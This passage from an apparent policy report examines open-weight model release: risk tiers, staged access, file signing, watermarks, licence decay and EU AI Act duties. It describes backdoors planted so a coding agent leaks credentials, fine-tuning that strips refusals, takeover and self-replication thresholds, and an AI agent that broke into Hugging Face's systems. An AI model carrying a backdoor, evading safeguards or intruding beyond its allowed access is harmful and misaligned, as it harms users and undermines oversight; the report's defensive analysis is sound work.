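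The boundaries between the levels move whenever someone else releases a model. L2 is also narrow. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills at the time of testing, did about as well on short cyber tasks in June 2026 as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. If the best open models are only a few months behind closed ones, a developer that overtakes them is already close to L3.

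A model's level can drop even if the model doesn't change. A model that DeepSeek rates L2 in June becomes L1 in September if a rival has published a stronger one in the meantime. According to IT之家, red-line analysis is a condition only from L2 upwards, so if the strongest open model had already crossed a red line, DeepSeek could publish anything slightly weaker without checking whether it had crossed the line too. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem of small increments in discussing marginal risk, and the policy deals with it only at the upper two levels.

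### Green, yellow and red zones

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai sort releases into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as published and for versions that others might strip of safeguards or fine-tune maliciously. The developer publishes the weights with normal documentation and watches for reports of harm.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by the sites that host the files. The developer restricts or stages access.
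- Red: the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones release. If it discovers this only after publishing, it has to rely on others, such as hosting platforms and defenders, to limit the damage.

The zones come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers AI models in general. For a yellow model, that framework relies on checking customers' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing the model's use. None of these safeguards can be enforced once the weights are public. A model that is safe enough to sell as a service may therefore be too risky to publish, and Concordia AI and Z.ai set lower thresholds for open weights.

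They judge where a threshold belongs by weighing four things together:

1. Deployment environment. A hosted model runs under its provider's rules, while a downloaded one may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project.
2. Threat source. A single release reaches every kind of user at once, from people who never alter a model to teams with the resources of an AI company, and a developer cannot admit some and exclude others.
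3. Enabling capability. For a hosted model, this is what the product can do with its protections running. For open weights, it is the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
4. Societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Examples include better cybersecurity and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too risky to publish this year but acceptable in two years if defences improve. Open weights can speed up that improvement, because defenders can run and adapt their own copies. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula for combining these four factors, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

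DeepSeek rates loss of control alongside the other risks, but Concordia AI and Z.ai leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse. They see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

### One model through both schemes

Suppose a developer has removed a model's safeguards, strengthened its risky abilities and scored it from 0 to 100 in each of DeepSeek's areas. Suppose also that it turns the judgement of Concordia AI and Z.ai into numbers, and starts the yellow zone at 65 for a hosted service and at 50 for public weights. (All the figures are invented, and neither organisation publishes thresholds of this kind.)

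| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek level | Zone as a hosted service | Zone as public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60 | 50 | 75 | L2 | Green | Yellow |
| Chemistry and biology | 55 | 62 | 80 | L1 | Green | Yellow |
| Manipulation | 40 | 45 | 50 | L1 | Green | Green |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 45 | L1 | Green | Green |

Because of the model's hacking score, DeepSeek's policy requires the developer to compare the model with its red lines, reduce the risk, get approval and consider a staged release. The developer doesn't need to do further work on biology, because people can already download a model with more biological knowledge.

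Under the zones, the developer can sell access to the model immediately but must restrict or stage the release of its weights because of both biology and hacking risks. The developer could object that a model scoring 62 in biology is already public. Concordia AI and Z.ai partly accept that argument, since they consider the added risk minimal when a model only repeats abilities that are available elsewhere at low cost. But they also want developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up.

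If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 63 in hacking, the developer's new model falls to L1 in every area under DeepSeek's policy, and the developer can publish it the same day. The model's zone stays yellow unless the developer decides that the competitor's release has made its own irrelevant. A relative rule is easier to apply because a developer can run the same test on two models and compare the scores, while an absolute rule is harder to erode, but only if the developer can defend where it set the threshold.

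Even the relative rule depends on the choice of test. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws. That put it ahead of the best American models in the comparison (83.8 and 83.6). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, ahead of the open models but well behind those two (78.0 and 76.5). DeepSeek would have rated GLM-5.3 L3 for hacking using CyberGym alone, but L2 using ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench is the better guide here because turning a flaw into an attack is closer to the harm that matters, but a developer that wants to publish has an obvious incentive to pick the test that gives the lower rating.

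### The steps between closed and open

DeepSeek writes that developers more often have to decide through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. Concordia AI and Z.ai say nearly the same. Thinking Machines considered these channels when it planned its own releases. It treats each one as a way to collect evidence and give defenders time, and thinks a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it.

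| Step | What the developer can learn | What it can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers use the model on the developer's servers | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that its own staff missed | All access |
| The public uses a monitored service | How people really misuse the model, and how often | Any user's access, or the model itself |
| Customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's servers | What the model becomes after others train it, including which safeguards they lose | Access and the fine-tuned copies |
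| Approved researchers study the weights and internal signals | How safeguards fail inside the model, and how far its abilities can rise | Access, if the weights stay on machines the developer controls |
| Anyone can download the weights | What outsiders choose to report | Nothing |

Taking back access prevents only future use. A developer that closes an account cannot recall an attack tool the customer has already built, or the model's answers, which someone else may use to train another model.

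Early access for defenders works like responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately before telling the public. Fine-tuning access lets defenders build their own tools. For example, Thinking Machines says the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

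Hosted fine-tuning deserves more attention from developers of base models than it gets. The main reason to want a base model is to train it into something else, and services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker let customers do that with their own data and training methods while the weights stay with the provider. The provider can monitor the training, keep its filters running and cut off customers who break the rules. It still needs to check the training data, since Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Hosted fine-tuning can't replace downloadable weights for a hospital that must keep its data on its own machines, or for a researcher who wants to be able to repeat an experiment in five years.

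Thinking Machines stresses that the steps do not have to end in public weights. It has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next step or what should make a developer stop, but it has promised a more detailed framework.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. In February it announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a version with 124 million, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers, including a group at the Middlebury Institute that showed how extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

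The delay gave researchers nine months to study OpenAI's model, but in August two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full-size version that they had trained themselves. A staged release can withhold a capability only until someone else makes it available.

Meta's LLaMA shows how approved access can fail. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on their own computers. Meta had vetted the applicants, but because it sent them the files, one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to make the weights public. A developer that wants to be able to end researchers' access has to keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers work there, which is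 slower and more expensive for everyone.

GPT-2 and the original LLaMA were base models with no refusal training for anyone to remove, so restricting access was the only safeguard OpenAI and Meta had.

### GLM-5.3 as a staged release

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would delay the weights by two weeks and use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Its security partners got access first, followed by ordinary customers through Z.ai's own service. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai kept the sensitive exploit-building features for the vetted partners. Z.ai published the weights after finishing its evaluations. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

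Z.ai had good reason to hesitate. When its staff scaled up post-training to improve the model's coding, its hacking ability grew faster than they expected. On ExploitBench, the new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Z.ai also used this ability for defence. When it announced the model, it opened a public record of 2,436 security flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

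Two weeks is very little time for defenders. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and many organisations take longer than that to install the fix. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the open-ended ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview had given its chosen defenders about four months' head start by the time GLM-5.3 appeared.

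The delay did not produce lasting safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques and concluded in September that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. According to Axios, Z.ai had acknowledged in August that it would lose control over how people modified or used the model. In those two weeks, Z.ai could have learned how capable the model was and which flaws to report, but it could not have made the refusals survive fine-tuning.

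The size of the danger is disputed. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models close to the best in hacking would probably speed up attacks considerably. But DeepLearning.AI cites a British and American test in which Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. On Z.ai's run of the same benchmark, though, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 to K3's 32.2, so the K3 test offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

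### Rating a base checkpoint

Concordia AI and Z.ai give no separate rule for base checkpoints, so a developer has to work out how their guidance applies to one. They observe that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a model's weights are public. A base model has had no safety training, so its remaining risk is the full risk from its capabilities, with no reduction for refusals. If that risk is too high, the developer can filter the training data, restrict access or withhold the model.

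A base model's own scores are too low to rate it by, because post-training can raise them. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and its model card attributes every gain between them to post-training. If Z.ai had published that base model in June and rated it by what GLM-5.2 could do, the rating would have been out of date by August, when more post-training had raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4. Few downloaders could repeat that post-training, but a large company or a government could, and could then publish the result.

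A base checkpoint should therefore get at least the same rating as the strongest post-trained version its developer has made from it. For example, the base checkpoint of the invented model in the table might score 35 in hacking when testers show it a few examples, which would put it at L1 and in the green zone. But the post-trained version scores 60, so the base checkpoint also belongs at L2 and in the yellow zone.

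A developer with only a base model has no post-trained version whose rating it can reuse, so unless it does private post-training, it has to leave a wide margin for what others could achieve. The rating can also become outdated. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend retesting a model whenever its post-training methods change, but after a base release, other people make those changes. Their list of triggers would be more useful for base models if the developer also retested its published checkpoint each time it found a better training method. It could no longer withdraw the model, but it would know what to warn defenders about and how to rate its next base model.

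For a small model, none of this needs to take long. Prelude 9B would probably be L1 in every area no matter how well someone trained it.

### When withholding is worth its cost

The schemes assume that a developer should withhold a sufficiently dangerous model. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to work out how dangerous is too dangerous to release. He wrote the piece after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

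Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models with this ability would kill around 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had it. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase of around 0.3 points or some allowance for worse pandemics. The estimate depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic, which nobody knows. He valued the damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

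He nevertheless concluded that publishing would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%. He thought open weights reduce that risk somewhat by helping researchers outside AI companies study AI safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Even a small reduction in a risk that large could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. He thought a company that released weights on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He would not campaign for such releases, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them.

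His view changes at higher levels of ability. He expected open weights to be harmful overall once a model could do either of these:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast;
- survive, copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

He was less sure about a third case, a model that could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought releasing its weights would probably be harmful too.

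Someone who thinks the chance of AI takeover is 1% instead of 30% would reach the opposite conclusion about the weaker models, because the benefit would shrink while the deaths stayed the same. The argument also depends on how much outside researchers use the largest open models. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek models and mostly worked with versions of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which would give most of the research benefit at much less risk. In another reply, someone pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones.

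Staged access weakens Greenblatt's case for publishing. He says the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. A company that let approved researchers fine-tune its model and examine its internal signals on its own servers would provide much of what he values without giving the weights to everyone. Few companies do this on the scale he has in mind, so for now the choice is often between public weights and very limited research.

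He also wanted any company that publishes such a model to filter virology out of its training data and to campaign for better screening of DNA orders. He guessed that filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

### Self-set margins and missing outside checks

DeepSeek decides for itself where its red lines lie and what margin is sufficient. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still taking shape. That is accurate, since nobody has a measured threshold for, say, dangerous manipulation. But a company under commercial pressure could therefore find its margin sufficient without breaking its own policy. Concordia AI and Z.ai add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for a hosted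 model, and want developers to report that uncertainty. A developer that followed this advice would at least have a reason to test well, because weaker tests would require a wider margin.

An ethics committee at DeepSeek supervises the policy and approves L2 releases. The Vietnamese news service Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the committee will have at least seven members and that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year. The committee may include outside experts but does not have to. Nothing in these arrangements requires DeepSeek to show an outsider the evidence before it publishes the weights, and DeepSeek keeps its record of the safety margin internal. Chinese companies have published little of this kind of evidence so far. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for 3.6%, or about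 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

Staged release makes outside checks practical, even when the developer does not arrange them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before the weights were out, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes had no power to stop the release, and filters on a hosted model can hide abilities that the weights would reveal. A developer that wanted a real check would therefore give testers a version without filters and say in advance which results would make it delay publishing the weights.

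The strongest practical objection to withholding a model's weights is that comparable models are already public. If Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a model as capable as one that DeepSeek withholds, DeepSeek's decision does little to stop attackers but still prevents its customers from running its best model on their own machines. Inc. Russia expects some of these customers to become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service and others to switch to competing open models. A company can therefore gain commercially from withholding its best model on safety grounds, which is a reason to ask for the evidence behind each decision.

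The objection is convincing for a model well below the best open ones, and DeepSeek's L1 already accounts for it. At the frontier, no comparable open model exists when the developer makes its decision. Most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate would come from the first release of a model with the dangerous ability, since later releases would add much less. The company making that first release is also the only one that can still delay everybody's access to the ability. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use the time to patch software, or if governments use it to make DNA suppliers check their orders.

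## Publishing the files safely and tracking copies

People who download a model need to be able to check that the files are the developer's own and find out how the developer made them. The developer can arrange both before release with well-understood methods that take little effort. Tracking copies after release is much harder, because fine-tuning weakens watermarks, licence terms disappear from the record within a few generations of derived models, and hosting sites can remove a model's page but not the copies people have made.

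### Preparing the files

The developer first has to protect the weights until release day. Anyone who steals them early bypasses the remaining tests and access limits, and anyone who can write to the storage can alter the model before release. RAND's recommended controls include isolating the storage from outside access and regularly scanning for vulnerabilities in the systems that manage the weights.

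Weights can also leak through vetted partners, as Meta found with LLaMA. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard described in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Partners receive encrypted weights. A partner's machine must send cryptographic evidence of its hardware and software to a key server, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later. The standard is still a preview, and its 91 public tests check the logic with synthetic certificates, not real hardware. It also cannot detect an attacker who has physically extracted a key from an approved chip, so developers still need to vet their partners.

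Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* cites researchers at F5 Labs, who say attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files and warn against treating a hosting site's scans as a guarantee. A safer format, such as safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of their layout. Some models also need custom code to run, and a safe weight format doesn't make that code safe, so the developer should publish it in readable form. The developer should also convert the weights before final testing, so that it tests the files it will publish.

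The developer then computes a checksum for each file. This is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different string. With the common SHA-256 method, it is 64 characters long. Prelude 9B would take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and anyone could check all of it by comparing a few strings. But someone who breaks into the download page could replace both the model and its checksums.

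A cryptographic signature solves this problem. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other, preferably on its own website as well as the hosting site. It lists all the checksums in one file, called a manifest, and signs it with the private key. A user's software checks the signature with the public key, then compares the checksums with the downloaded files. The manifest should also cover the tokenizer, the settings, any code and the model card, so the card must be final before signing. If a release has several checkpoints, as Ling-3.0 does, the manifest should label each one so that nobody can pass off one stage as another.

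### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files match the ones signed with the developer's private key, which protects users even if someone breaks into the hosting site. In July 2026 an AI agent got into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running in an internal test with lowered safety requirements, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. SAN does not report that the agent altered any model files, but people who checked developers' signatures would have noticed if it had.

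A valid signature cannot prove that the developer signed the model, since a thief could have signed it with a stolen key. It also cannot prove that the model is safe. For example, the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into data that a developer will train on. If a developer unknowingly trains on a poisoned public dataset, finds nothing wrong in its tests and signs the model, the signature will be valid, and people who check it will still receive a model with the backdoor.

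Help Net Security describes two recent experiments that planted backdoors in open-weight models. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, altered an Alibaba model so that it leaked project credentials while working as a coding agent, and its researchers think almost none of the tools companies run today would detect this. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In both cases the researchers altered a model after its developer had published it, so comparing the altered model with the signed original would have exposed the change. Poisoned pretraining data is harder to deal with because no clean original exists. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies properties of backdoored models that could help in building a scanner, but nobody can rely on such a scanner yet.

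Developers can prepare for poisoning by logging the source of each part of the corpus and the training step at which the model read it. If someone later reports a bad source, the developer can work out which checkpoints were exposed. With a model like Prelude 9B, which has frequent checkpoints, researchers could compare the model just before and just after it read that source. These records help only once somebody has found the poisoned data.

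### Origin before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper's central advice, as quoted by Help Net Security, is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use the model's signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does. If the model is unsigned, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

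The order matters because a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that an altered copy can have weaker protections but still do ordinary tasks as well as the original, so it may seem normal in use.

The advice is sound but hard to follow for compressed copies, which many people use because they fit on a home computer. Compression stores each weight with less precision, which changes the files, so the developer's checksums no longer match. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new files, but the signature proves only who published them. Developers can solve much of this problem by compressing the model themselves and signing those copies too.

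On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of behaviour tests and training tools developed with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a public safety index using the same risk categories tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, to check that stronger safeguards don't make a model less useful. A company can check a base model's origin on the day of download, but tests of how the model handles requests will mean little until the company has post-trained it.

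### What a base model's card must tell people who align it

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had any safety-specific fields. Safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

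Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that gives a model's origins more weight than its benchmark scores. Much of their template covers refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are of little use to someone starting from a base model. That person needs to know what pretraining has already put into the model or kept out of it. Adapting the template to the evidence on filtering, values and tampering gives this list:

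- **Checkpoint:** the training step and number of tokens, whether midtraining had finished, whether the developer averaged several checkpoints, and where to find the others.
- **Data:** its sources, dates and languages, how much of it was instruction-style or synthetic text, and which AI models wrote, rated or selected any of it.
- **Filtering:** the subjects, the method, the stages of training it covered, how much text it removed, and how much a comparison model without filtering knew.
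- **Values:** any documents the developer added to shape how the model behaves as an AI assistant.
- **Tests:** scores on dangerous knowledge with solved examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning, with the number of steps and kind of data.
- **Known faults:** passages it repeats word for word, weak languages, biases, and anything the developer did not test.
- **Missing safeguards:** a plain statement that the model has no training to refuse requests or to ignore instructions hidden in documents, with the uses to avoid.
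- **Help for adapters:** the tokenizer's special markers and whether the model saw them in pretraining, any safety data the developer can share, and which tests to repeat after fine-tuning.
- **Contact:** an address for reporting faults.

A short claim isn't enough in the entry on filtering. "We removed cyber data" could mean that the developer filtered its whole corpus or only the data for midtraining and later stages, as Moonshot seems to have done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone planning to build a coding assistant would need different tests in each case.

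Developers may also have to track which other companies' models helped produce their training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces this for SmolLM3, a small open model. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated pages for educational value, those ratings were used to train a classifier, the classifier was used to build a mathematics dataset called FineMath, and SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath. Meta's licence forbids using Llama 3's output to improve most other language models, but it is unclear whether this restriction covers ratings. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face even declare their training datasets in the field meant for them.

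Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to describe their models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites. For a base model, publishing the training data is a stronger check.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's writing that software can detect. In a common design, the model picks certain "green" tokens slightly more often, and a detector that has the secret list of green tokens checks whether those tokens appear unusually often. Most methods add the pattern as the model chooses each token, but anyone running a downloaded copy can skip that step, so an open-weight developer has to build the watermark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that train a model to imitate a watermarked one and others that edit the weights directly.

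*OpenStamp* (2026) introduces a method that edits the model's last layer, which gives each possible next token its score. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, explain how its detector works. The developer publishes the marked model and keeps an unmarked copy. For each token in a text, the detector compares the token's probability under the two models and adds up the results:

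Λ = Σ log (q / p)

Here q is the token's probability under the marked model and p is its probability under the unmarked one. The detector reports a watermark when Λ reaches a threshold, τ. If the unmarked model wrote the text, the chance of a false alarm is at most e^−τ, so a threshold of 4.6 limits it to about 1%. This bound doesn't cover text written by people or other models.

Shekhar and colleagues tested 64-token passages from marked versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. When they compressed the models to eight bits per weight or removed 30% of the weights, the detector still recognised between 85.6% and 94.8% of passages. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, it recognised 28.8% of Llama's passages and 11.6% of Mistral's. Longer passages should be easier to recognise because each token adds evidence.

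Other watermarks have lasted longer. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that its watermark was still substantially detectable after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes one that survived every merging method tested. But Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2025 that no watermark withstood all the common modifications. In the *OpenStamp* tests, every watermark weakened during 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, although OpenStamp's held up best.

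Watermarks are particularly ill-suited to base models. People usually download a base model to fine-tune it, often on instructions. *OpenStamp* notes that after instruction tuning, a watermark can remain strong in general text but be weaker in answers to instructions. Watermarking also depends on keeping the unmarked model private. If a developer publishes its original base model for research, or checkpoints from before it added the watermark, anyone can use a model without one.

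### Inferring ancestry from the weights

A model's weights can also help identify related models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that the distance between two models' weights tends to match how far apart they are in the family tree, and used those distances to reconstruct the tree without documentation.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) tests a newer method, Trace, which compares mathematical patterns in the weights to tell whether two models share a base checkpoint, belong to the same series or are unrelated. It perfectly separated pairs with a shared base, which scored at least 0.997, from pairs that only belonged to the same series, which scored at most 0.930. It was less accurate at telling models in the same series from unrelated ones, scoring 0.850 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

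If a developer finds a fault in a base model it has already published, it could search hosting sites for models built on that checkpoint, including those with empty model cards. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a public map of models and the changes that connect them, because most models in public repositories have no documentation.

Trace needs the weights, so it can't identify a model from its output or examine one that a company runs privately. Someone could also alter a model's weights to hide its origin, and good results on ordinary model families are weak evidence of how well Trace would work in that case.

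### Whether licence terms reach derivatives

Some model licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, but people who use a derivative model will know about the restriction only if its maker repeats it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) tests how often that happens across 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. Evidence of restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, where a step means one model built from another. At that rate, about 59% would remain after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of models lacked enough public information to determine which restrictions applied. The study measured only what the pages disclose, so it does not show whether the restrictions are still legally binding.

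The researchers also modelled two remedies. Requiring each derivative to inherit its parent's stated terms helped only with near-complete enforcement, because many families contain a model with no terms to pass on. Requiring every model to declare its terms helped even with moderate enforcement. They compared Hugging Face with PyPI, a site for sharing Python packages, which carry machine-readable declarations, and concluded that open sharing does not in itself cause the collapse.

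More licence terms disappear when someone puts a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* finds that licences written for machine learning, which often restrict how a model may be used, were kept in only 4.2% of such steps.

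Many releases have no use restrictions to pass on. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models they studied had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models come under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and change them. A developer that wants to forbid certain uses should put the ban in the licence. Chae and colleagues drafted a version of Apache 2.0 that does this. That licence would tell honest users what the developer allows, but would not stop people who ignore it.

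### Hosting sites and incident reports

Hosting sites can remove models that break their rules, but copies may already be elsewhere. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, that had their safety training deliberately removed. The researchers also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or 2.4 per original. Most copies were published by different people from those who made the originals, so removing an original leaves its copies in place, some of them on other sites such as Ollama. These figures count pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and the researchers used an AI model to classify the pages.

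Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a site could remove far more copies by acting against a few busy accounts than by targeting individual models. The second-largest account and its models have disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data.

Sites also have to decide what to remove. Of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used these models, 10a Labs classified 25% as explicitly malicious, and the rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses. A rule against removing safety training would not cover base models, which never had any. Ownership could complicate these decisions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA, which makes its own open models, is expected to buy Hugging Face. NVIDIA would then set the removal rules for a site that also hosts its competitors' models.

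Incident reports can help catch faults that automatic methods miss. When someone reports harmful behaviour, the developer tries to reproduce it on the signed original. If the original has the fault, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version and contact the makers of derivatives. If only a derivative has it, the report should go to whoever modified the model. Chae and colleagues' template includes a contact for safety concerns and a responsible disclosure process.

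When a copy of a model has a new name and an empty model card, its users don't know whom to report problems to. Developers can ask people who adapt a base model to keep its name, checksum and contact address in their own cards. This takes almost no effort, but past experience with licence terms suggests that many won't do it unless hosting sites require it.

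## Laws and policy choices

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American and Chinese rules require a developer to train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing its weights, so a developer that publishes only a base model is usually within the law. Its obligations depend mostly on how much computing power it used. Most people who modify the model afterwards have even fewer obligations, because they don't use enough computing power to count as its developer.

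### What the AI Act requires of a base model's developer

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for the products built on them. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) gives the European Commission's test. A model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single calculations) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The test does not require a model to follow instructions, so a base model can meet it.

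A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Prelude 9B has nine billion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens, which took about 5.4 × 10^23 floating-point operations, or about five times the threshold of 10^23. Its developers therefore count as providers of a general-purpose model, even though Prelude can't hold a conversation.

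According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models can avoid the documentation duty if they use a free and open-source licence, do not monetise the model, and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

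The exemption helps small developers, but it removes the duty that would most help someone aligning a base model, which is to give documentation to those who build on the model. A start-up is entitled to that documentation when it builds on a closed model, but with an exempt open model it has to rely on whatever the developer chose to put in the model card.

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The provider of any such model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the provider must consider those that come from other people's use of the model. For open weights,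 that should include use after somebody has removed the model's refusals.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that has published its weights can only take down its own download page, not the copies others have already downloaded.

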